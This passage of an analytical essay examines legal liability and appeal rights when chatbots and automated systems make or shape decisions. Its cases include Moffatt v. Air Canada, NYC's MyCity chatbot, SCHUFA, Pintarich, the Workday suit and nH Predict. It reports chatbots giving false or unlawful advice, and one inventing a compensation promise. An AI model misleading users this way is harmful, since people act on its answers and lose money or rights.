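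Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for almost three months. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But Air Canada did not pay. Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is now probably the best-known ruling on a company's chatbot.

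Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". "Separate legal entity" is his paraphrase, so the airline may never have made the argument it became notorious for. Taken literally, its argument was broader, because it would also have covered wrong information from human staff.

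Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline pointed to the correct information on the linked page, but Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

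He awarded $650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to $812.02. (The decision contains two mistakes in addition, of $10 each, and both went against Moffatt.)

The ruling is a weak precedent because no court has to follow it. Within days, the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The evidence was also thin, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not produce. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a company could protect itself with a well-drafted clause or a prominent warning. A warning would make it harder for a customer to prove that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The result still seems right, and Rivers needed no new law to reach it, because companies have long had to take care over what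 they tell their customers.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose AI app about a university. The app described a campus that did not exist, repeated that it was real, and then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if this was wrong, with a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court dismissed the claim because an AI system has no legal status of its own and the developer had not authorised it to make promises. The man also had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered harm, and he had not acted on the false information.

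Neither ruling treats the chatbot as a legal person. Rivers therefore attributed the chatbot's words to the company, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot's promise could not be attributed to anyone. Much of the difference comes from the facts. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt spent money because of the answer. An agency or company that uses a chatbot to explain its own services is in much the same position as the airline.

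Someone who never used a chatbot can also have a legal claim over what it says. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for the chatbot's false public statement that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). A warning to users would probably be a poor defence, since the association had not relied on the answer.

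### Official advice that people may not rely on

A few weeks after the Moffatt ruling, New York City's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel on AI. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that a government must not lose the public's trust in that way. He probably did not intend a legal claim, but American law does generally make it harder to hold a government liable than a company for what its chatbot says.

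Cauble's *Disclaimers* illustrates the position with examples from the Interactive Tax Assistant, a question-and-answer tool on the website of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In one, a graduate asks whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree from her taxable income, wrongly concludes from the answer that she can, and takes the degree for that reason. Tax law still does not allow the deduction. If she claims it, the IRS can refuse it and may add a penalty, although she may have a defence if she acted in good faith and with reasonable cause. The opposite mistake can also be expensive. A student who pays tax on a swimming scholarship because of the tool's answer, and later discovers that she owed none, gets no extra time to correct her return.

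The principle predates chatbots. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder had lost six months of disability benefits after following a government employee's wrong advice about how much he could earn. The US Supreme Court refused to restore the money because Congress had not authorised the payment. The argument for this rule is that a careless official could otherwise change the law for whoever asked. The argument against it is that the government invites people to ask for advice, then leaves them to pay for its mistakes.

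Automation strengthens both arguments. A faulty tool may give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, so honouring it would cost the government more, but the tool also misleads far more people than one official could. Protecting people from penalties while still collecting the correct tax would be a reasonable compromise. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a government advisory body, recommended in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that agencies consider such a defence, let users keep a dated record of the conversation, and tell them prominently if the agency may depart from the tool's answer.

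The Interactive Tax Assistant's disclaimer is a reference to section 6404(f) of the tax code, which few taxpayers are likely to recognise. In October 2023 Cauble surveyed 2,404 people online about hypothetical cases. In two scenarios where the tool had been too strict, 56% and 48% of respondents wrongly expected the taxpayer to get extra time to correct the return. In two where it had been too generous, 36% and 49% thought the taxpayer would escape a penalty. Respondents made similar assumptions about printed IRS guidance and the telephone helpline, so the misunderstanding is about official advice generally rather than machines.

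New York City's chatbot, MyCity, shows how little a disclaimer can do. The city launched it in October 2023 to give business owners "trusted information" about its rules. Besides the advice about tips, journalists found that it told shopkeepers they could refuse cash and landlords that they could reject tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare cases. The city then added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that the chatbot said yes when the journalists asked whether they could use it for professional business advice. The warning did nothing for any waiter whose employer had kept part of the tips on the chatbot's advice. The waiter's best claim would be against the employer, who would have a poor defence.

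The city shut down the chatbot because of press reports and a budget gap. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, and by 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026). Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. A law the city council passed in 2025 requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, which is supposed to set up a process for public complaints about the city's algorithms. The budget included $1.4 million for six employees, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign in July that the office existed.

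Human advice is not necessarily more reliable than a chatbot's. In 2025 Canadian auditors called the federal tax agency with general questions, and its staff answered only 17% of those about individual tax correctly, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (2025). The agency's chatbot, Charlie, was right about a third of the time, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reported. Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Six questions are far too few to measure accuracy, and the agency has since replaced Charlie's fixed rules with generative AI. Still, callers misled by staff need as much protection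 as chatbot users do.

### A letter that nobody had read

The leading Australian case on what counts as a decision began when Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest on Pintarich's tax debt. Pintarich owed about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and a further $335,000 in interest. The request went to an official named Celantano, who discussed it with both men by phone. Celantano then typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter dated 8 December 2014. In the letter, which Celantano had not read before it went out, the tax office agreed to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", an amount that included interest, by the end of January.

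Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. He paid about $318,000 less than the total on his last statement. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it formally agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already waived almost all the interest in 2014 and had no power to decide again.

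The Federal Court of Australia rejected Pintarich's appeal by two votes to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision generally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not considered waiving the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The letter therefore did not express a decision to waive it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

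Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether an official with the necessary authority, doing his normal work, had produced something that others would understand as a decision. People could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but not a letter from the official in charge of the file. He compared the template to a typist. If Celantano had dictated the letter and signed it without reading it, the tax office could not have disowned it because of a typing error. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, since agencies were handing more of their decisions to machines, and suggested that the human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past".

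The dissent offers a more persuasive rule for people who deal with the state, because they can see only the letter. Under the majority's rule, an agency can defeat an apparently final decision with evidence of what an official was thinking, which the recipient has little means of testing. The majority's worry is still serious, since a faulty template could give away a great deal of public money without anybody considering whether the law allowed it. But Kerr's approach would not necessarily have bound the tax office permanently. He pointed out that an agency can sometimes treat a seriously mistaken decision as void and make it again, an argument the tax office chose not to use.

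Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He raised these points only on appeal, and all three judges refused to consider them so late. The court never ruled on whether the tax office had to keep its word. An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

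If every decision needed a human mind, a fully automated system's output would count as a decision only if a statute said so, as British and Australian social security law does. A person facing a computer-generated demand could argue that it has no force because nobody decided anything, but the agency could argue on the same basis that there is nothing for a court to review. The majority left room to avoid both results by accepting that its test might not suit every issue. Legislation that expressly authorises a computer to decide, which Australia's drafting guidance now asks for, is a better solution than leaving each claimant to argue the point.

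### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has approached the question from the perspective of the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A lender in Germany refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and delete his data. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

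In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the credit agency, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions. The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the agency, and not just the lender, to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

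The judgment partly answers the problem of many hands, because SCHUFA could not avoid responsibility by attributing the decision to the next organisation in the chain. The meaning of "strongly" is uncertain. A lender that rejects everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test, but a benefits agency that uses a score to choose files for an official to examine may not, even if the officials nearly always agree with the score. The court sent the consumer's own case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

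The courts in SCHUFA and Pintarich interpreted different laws, so the rulings do not strictly conflict, but the contrast matters to anyone designing such a law. The Australian judges asked whether a person had reached a conclusion before the letter was issued, and they found no decision. The European judges considered the score's effect on the consumer instead, and found that the company had made a decision despite its denial. The European approach seems better suited to automated systems, because there may be nobody whose thoughts a court could examine.

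### What an explanation has to contain

The next European case concerned a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused it to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand. She complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". But she still had to get the ruling enforced, and the enforcement court was unsure exactly what information the company had to give her.

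The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used and how. A mathematical formula is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a customer told that her score would have passed without two recent changes of address can check whether those addresses are right. If an AI system writes its own reasons, a plausible account of a procedure it did not use would not meet the court's requirement.

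Companies often object that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, and Idaho made the same objection about its Medicaid formula. The EU's top court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's interest in knowing (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied requests when a trade secret was involved. CK won a right to an explanation, but the ruling did not entitle CK to the phone contract.

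### Whether the vendor can be liable

The main US case on a vendor's responsibility concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none had hired him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He claimed the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered, much as SCHUFA had, that its customers made the decisions.

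American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency on the facts Mobley alleged, because it did not find workers for employers. But she let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, it should not matter that software did it. She distinguished this from a tool that only applies criteria the employer chose, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants.

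In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Both rulings decided which claims could proceed, and neither found that the software had discriminated.

A single case against the vendor can show how its software treated every applicant. Otherwise, a person rejected by 100 employers would have to sue them one at a time, without knowing which of them had used the software's recommendation. But Mobley's theory depends on discrimination law, so an applicant rejected because the software misread her CV would need some other legal ground. The test also gives vendors a reason to describe their products as passive tools, which makes how a customer set up the software important evidence.

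### Rights in force at the end of 2026

Most people will not bring a test case, so the rights they can use without one matter more to them. The table lists the main statutory rights in the EU and Britain, with Canada's government directive for comparison.

| Rule | Who can invoke it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Protection from such a decision unless she consented, a contract made it necessary or a law authorised it. In cases of consent or contract, she can have a person intervene, give her view and contest the result |
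| GDPR, Article 15 | The same people | An intelligible account of the procedure and of how it used their data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who considers that a significant decision, based on a listed high-risk AI system, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest it |
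| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Nobody directly, since it gives instructions to federal departments | Notice, an explanation and information about existing ways to appeal, if the department complies |

The GDPR's protection applies only to solely automated decisions, so an institution may avoid it by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of an AI system's output, including many about benefits, jobs and credit. However, Article 86 gives no right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same explanation.

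Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and that date appears to be unchanged. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems of this kind, including the rules for classifying them, to 2 December 2027. An institution could therefore argue that no decision qualifies yet, so a claimant cannot count on the right before December 2027.

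Britain, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that Britain had kept after leaving the EU. An institution may now make significant decisions by machine on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, provided it offers the safeguards in the table. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The British claimant whose Universal Credit falls can object after the decision but is no longer protected by a general prohibition. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

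Canada's directive, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, is in some ways more demanding than either. A department has to assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the assessment, and leave the final decision to a person where the impact is high. But the directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, so a claimant who gets no explanation still has to use whatever appeal or court review already exists for that type of decision.

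Canada also publishes a register of the AI systems its federal institutions use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found the register makes these systems visible but gives people no way to contest them. A resident can look up a system, but cannot use the entry to have a decision about herself reconsidered. The register may still help journalists or lawyers find a pattern.

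Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke, and they find a similar gap between the two in the United States. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. At the federal level, a 2024 memorandum required notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. The lack of notice weakens the appeal process, because someone who does not know that AI influenced a decision may not think to question it.

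### People who do not sue

These rulings covered only the people who sued. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, sent emails for months and argued his case alone over about $650. The tribunal ordered nothing for other passengers who might have received the same answer, and there is no public count of them. Pintarich lost and had to pay the tax office's costs, which would deter most people from challenging a smaller debt. CK obtained a ruling from the EU's highest court about a €10 contract, but only after she had won an earlier case and still not received an explanation.

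The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample of the disputes people start. An institution that expects to lose can pay the claimant to avoid a precedent. Australian officials tried to avoid one by reducing Masterton's debt to nil. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, and there would probably have been no ruling if Moffatt had accepted it. Cases that reach judgment therefore tend to involve a stubborn claimant or an institution that misjudged its chances. Pi and colleagues add that a victory may be partial or reversible, and advise challengers to treat getting the change made as a separate stage. Counting rulings for and against institutions would not show how often their AI systems are wrong or how often people get errors corrected.

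## What appeal statistics show

Appeals far outnumber court judgments. In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 refusals by the private insurers that provide much of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Politicians, journalists and lawyers use appeals to estimate how often an institution, or its software, decides wrongly. They usually rely on the appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that people challenge) and the reversal rate (the share of those challenges that succeed).

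### What a reversal can mean

A reversal on appeal may mean that the first decision was wrong, but it may also mean that the second reviewer had better evidence. For example, a hospital might forget to send an insurer the therapist's notes on a patient who needs a nursing home. The insurer refuses, then approves when the notes arrive with the appeal. Its refusal was reasonable on the evidence it had, although the patient still had to wait. An institution may also give way because arguing would cost more than paying.

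A failed appeal does not prove that the decision was right. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years before the Council of State abandoned it.

The appeal rate is even harder to interpret. A low rate may mean that the decisions are good, or that people are ill, don't understand the letter or don't expect to win. Hundreds of thousands of Australians paid Robodebt demands that had no legal basis, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a decision was correct.

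### Four million refusals

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare cover. The insurers require prior authorization, meaning advance approval, for expensive services such as chemotherapy and nursing home stays. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

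Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of refusals that were appealed, or about 9.3% of all refusals. They upheld another 2.2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, about 3.6 million refusals, so nobody knows how many of those would have been reversed on review. Any estimate of the share of all refusals that would be reversed therefore depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the unappealed ones.

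| Share of unappealed refusals that would fail on review | Share of all refusals that would fail |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed refusals | 80.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

Neither extreme is likely. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would put the true share below 80.7%, but the data do not show how far below. The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures always equals the share of refusals that nobody appealed, so a higher reversal rate would move the range without narrowing it. At Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, the range runs from 0.8% to 99.2%.

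All these figures cover only the insurer's own reconsideration. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, who may still reverse it. The calculation also assumes that any reviewer would decide a given case the same way, which may not be true. Estimating actual errors would require checking a random sample of refusals, including unappealed ones, against the patients' records and the coverage rules.

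### When nearly every appeal succeeds

The overall reversal rate averages over large differences between services. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the study refused 12% of requests, people appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. Because the other 82% of refusals were never appealed, the share that would have been reversed on review could be anywhere from 17.1% to 99.1%.

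The insurers reversed refusals much less often for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported that they reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing refusals, a figure that two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited in a July letter asking the company for an explanation. The figure does not mean that 99.7% of all the company's refusals were wrong. But an insurer that reverses almost every appealed refusal is probably refusing care it should cover, or refusing before it has the necessary records, and it could correct either fault without waiting for an appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) is therefore right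 to treat the high reversal rate as a reason for concern about the initial refusals.

The appeal procedure can also affect the reversal rate. HHS OIG has suggested that insurers may reconsider Medicare Advantage cases more carefully because an independent reviewer will see any refusal they uphold. If so, a better appeal system would produce more reversals even if the first decisions were no worse. An agency that judged its staff or software by reversals alone would have an incentive to make its appeals less thorough.

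### The apparent fall in 2025

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage for 2025. This is not directly comparable with KFF's 2024 figure of 80.7%, which covers appeals across Medicare Advantage. The 2025 figure covers only six large insurers with 69% of enrolment. It also excludes urgent requests, because most insurers did not publish appeal results for them.

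The insurers also published percentages without the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer by its enrolment. This can change the result considerably. Suppose two insurers have equal enrolment, and one reverses 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other reverses 40% of 1,000. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85%, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65%. Reversals may have become less common in 2025, but the published figures cannot establish that.

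### No separate count for software

Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they decided, how many they refused, how many refusals were appealed and how those appeals ended. These figures don't separate refusals made by software from refusals made by people. A refusal that a doctor considered for an hour counts the same as one that a doctor signed because a program recommended it. In 2026 the government began a pilot to collect figures for individual plans and services, which would help identify the treatments that insurers refuse most. As KFF describes it, the pilot would not show how insurers reached each decision.

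Nobody can use the public data to compare appeals before and after an insurer automated its decisions, or between automated and manual cases. The nearest available comparison concerns refusals. The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, a firm that manages such care using predictive software. But the purchase took place in 2020, when insurers could suspend prior authorization because of the pandemic, so some of the later rise may have been a return to normal checks. A new contractor can also change many things besides the software.

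A government trial that began in January 2026 is testing AI in prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare, the version the government runs directly, in six states. This trial also will not isolate the AI's effect on appeals. It introduces prior authorization for those services at the same time as the AI, so a rise in appeals could come from either. A better design would have people handle a random half of the requests without the software.

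The evidence on welfare benefits is even patchier. The closest equivalent in KFF's data is Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people on low incomes. Large insurers there reversed 47% of appealed refusals in 2025, but again nobody separated automated cases from the rest. Idaho raised 62% of the care budgets it reconsidered, but a formula had set all of them, so there was no manual group for comparison. Michigan's figures allow a rough comparison, although they come from the unemployment agency's review of its own fraud findings, not from appeals. They are better evidence of error than a reversal rate because they don't depend on who appealed. The error rate was 93% for findings that software made alone. IEEE Spectrum reported that the agency also judged about 44% of some 22,600 findings with some human involvement to be wrong. Human involvement may have prevented errors,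 but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The most widely repeated error rate for an insurer's algorithm comes from a lawsuit that patients and bereaved families filed against UnitedHealth in 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, naviHealth's program for forecasting how long a patient will need skilled nursing. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million other patients. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgment and knew that the model had "a 90% error rate".

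The plaintiffs derived this figure from appeals. They allege that more than 90% of refusals are reversed, by either the company itself or an administrative law judge. They give no source and make the claim "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both claims can be true only if the 90% refers to appealed refusals, since an appeal cannot reverse a refusal that nobody appealed. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, the share of all refusals that would fail on review could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

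The 0.2% appeal rate also doesn't apply to these Medicare Advantage patients, because it comes from a KFF study of insurance sold under the Affordable Care Act. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 was more than 50 times higher. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth deliberately does not contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, a reversal at that stage shows only that the company chose to pay.

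UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the program a planning aid. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed health professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it, and they pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the program's forecast.

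The company acknowledges, though, that coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. An early check can lead to an early refusal, even if the doctor who signs the refusal never sees the forecast. The plaintiffs also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. If that is true, the doctor's review would have been a weak safeguard.

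The inspector general's figures cannot settle this dispute because they cover admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023. It also says it does not use the program for inpatient rehabilitation, where UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. If so, nH Predict did not contribute to some of the company's highest refusal rates, but the company would still be responsible for them.

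Appeal counts can leave out much of what happens to a patient, as in the complaint's account of one plaintiff, Glennette Kell. She was in a nursing facility with a metal frame holding her injured leg still when UnitedHealth ended her cover in September 2023. An independent organisation reversed the decision on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent a second refusal the day before. She appealed again and lost, then lost a second-level appeal, although she still could not walk, and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation that November, she went home without nursing care because she expected more refusals. A count of her appeals would include one success and two failures, but not the care she never requested.

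### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The company could have kept or broken that promise whether or not the program was accurate, so the plaintiffs may win or lose without anyone establishing the program's error rate.

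On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board supervised it. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, which an outside expert would need to test the model thoroughly. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

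At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the alleged error rate and the reversal rate it is based on. At that point the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients or whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

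### Appeals that AI helps to write

People can now also use AI to challenge an institution's decision. A chatbot can explain a refusal in plain language, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in minutes. This could help those who give up because the procedure is too complicated, but may also produce more appeals than reviewers have time to read.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "agentic flooding" to mean an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They looked for examples in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them, including court claims, tax objections and requests for official documents. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The word "agentic" is a little misleading, since they found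 hardly any sign of AI agents submitting claims on their own.

The researchers used a language model to search for candidate cases and checked the results by hand. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, evidence showed that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials made that link in 58 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent people to have made the same mistake. Many people could make the same mistake, though, because officials everywhere read similar news about AI, and a flood of chatbot letters is a convenient excuse for a backlog. Only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The researchers make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused.

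Schmitz and colleagues' most relevant example is Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits. Some of these courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

If more people bring claims and the chance of winning stays the same, more people win. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims a year and 30% succeeded. If it now receives 1,550 with the same success rate, 465 people win instead of 300. Even if the rate fell to 20%, 310 people would win. The reversal rate can therefore fall while courts correct more decisions, so an agency should not cite a falling rate as proof that its decisions have improved.

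If the court in this example can decide only 1,000 cases a year, it ends the year with 550 undecided, more than six months' work, and everyone in the queue waits longer. A claimant without rent money may suffer more from the delay than she gains from a well-written letter. Very long submissions add to the delay, because a judge has to find the relevant point among thousands of pages, some of which the chatbot may have invented.

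### Fees and other ways to reduce demand

Governments can reduce demand quickly by charging a fee, limiting how many requests a person may make or closing an online channel. They had used measures like these in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia's government, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Such fees can also obstruct appeals, because people may need official records to show that a decision was wrong.

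A fee also discourages small claims more reliably than weak ones. Someone with an even chance of recovering €60 can expect €30 on average, so a €40 fee makes her claim not worth making. Someone with a 5% chance of winning €5,000 can expect €250 and would still pay. Refunding the fee to successful claimants would reduce this unfairness, but the poorest would still have to find the money first. A limit on the number of claims is fairer in that respect, but it wouldn't prevent a 4,000-page letter. A page limit that claimants can get permission to exceed for good reason seems a better solution to that problem than a charge.

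Schmitz and colleagues prefer to expand capacity, for instance with structured forms and secure digital identity, but acknowledge that these changes can take years. In 21 cases, governments had responded with their own AI tools. The strain was moderate in most of the 84 cases, so few agencies yet have a strong argument for emergency restrictions.

An agency facing a surge in appeals should check how many succeed before it tries to deter them. If most of the additional appeals fail even after careful review, the agency has some reason to screen out hopeless ones. If most succeed, as with skilled nursing refusals, the agency is creating much of the extra work itself, and a fee for appealing would only make it easier to leave its first decisions uncorrected.

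## Experiments on trust in institutions that use AI

Distrust can do harm long before an appeal, because someone who distrusts an agency may never apply. Researchers usually study trust by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a vignette, a short description of an imaginary situation.

### Five versions of a public service

Wuttke and colleagues wrote vignettes about three British public services: tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Their 1,198 participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, and resembled the UK population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read about all three services in random order and saw one of five versions of each, chosen at random.

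In the first version, people do the work. In the second, an AI system does much of it faster and more consistently. The other three repeat these benefits and each add a paragraph about one of the three problems from the researchers' theory of delegation. In the dependency version, officials have lost the expertise to check the AI or do without it. In the contestability version, a person who disagrees with the AI faces a long and difficult appeal. In the assessability version, the manufacturer keeps the system's workings secret, and even the officials who use it do not fully understand them.

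After each vignette, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted government and how strongly they felt that control over public decisions was being lost.

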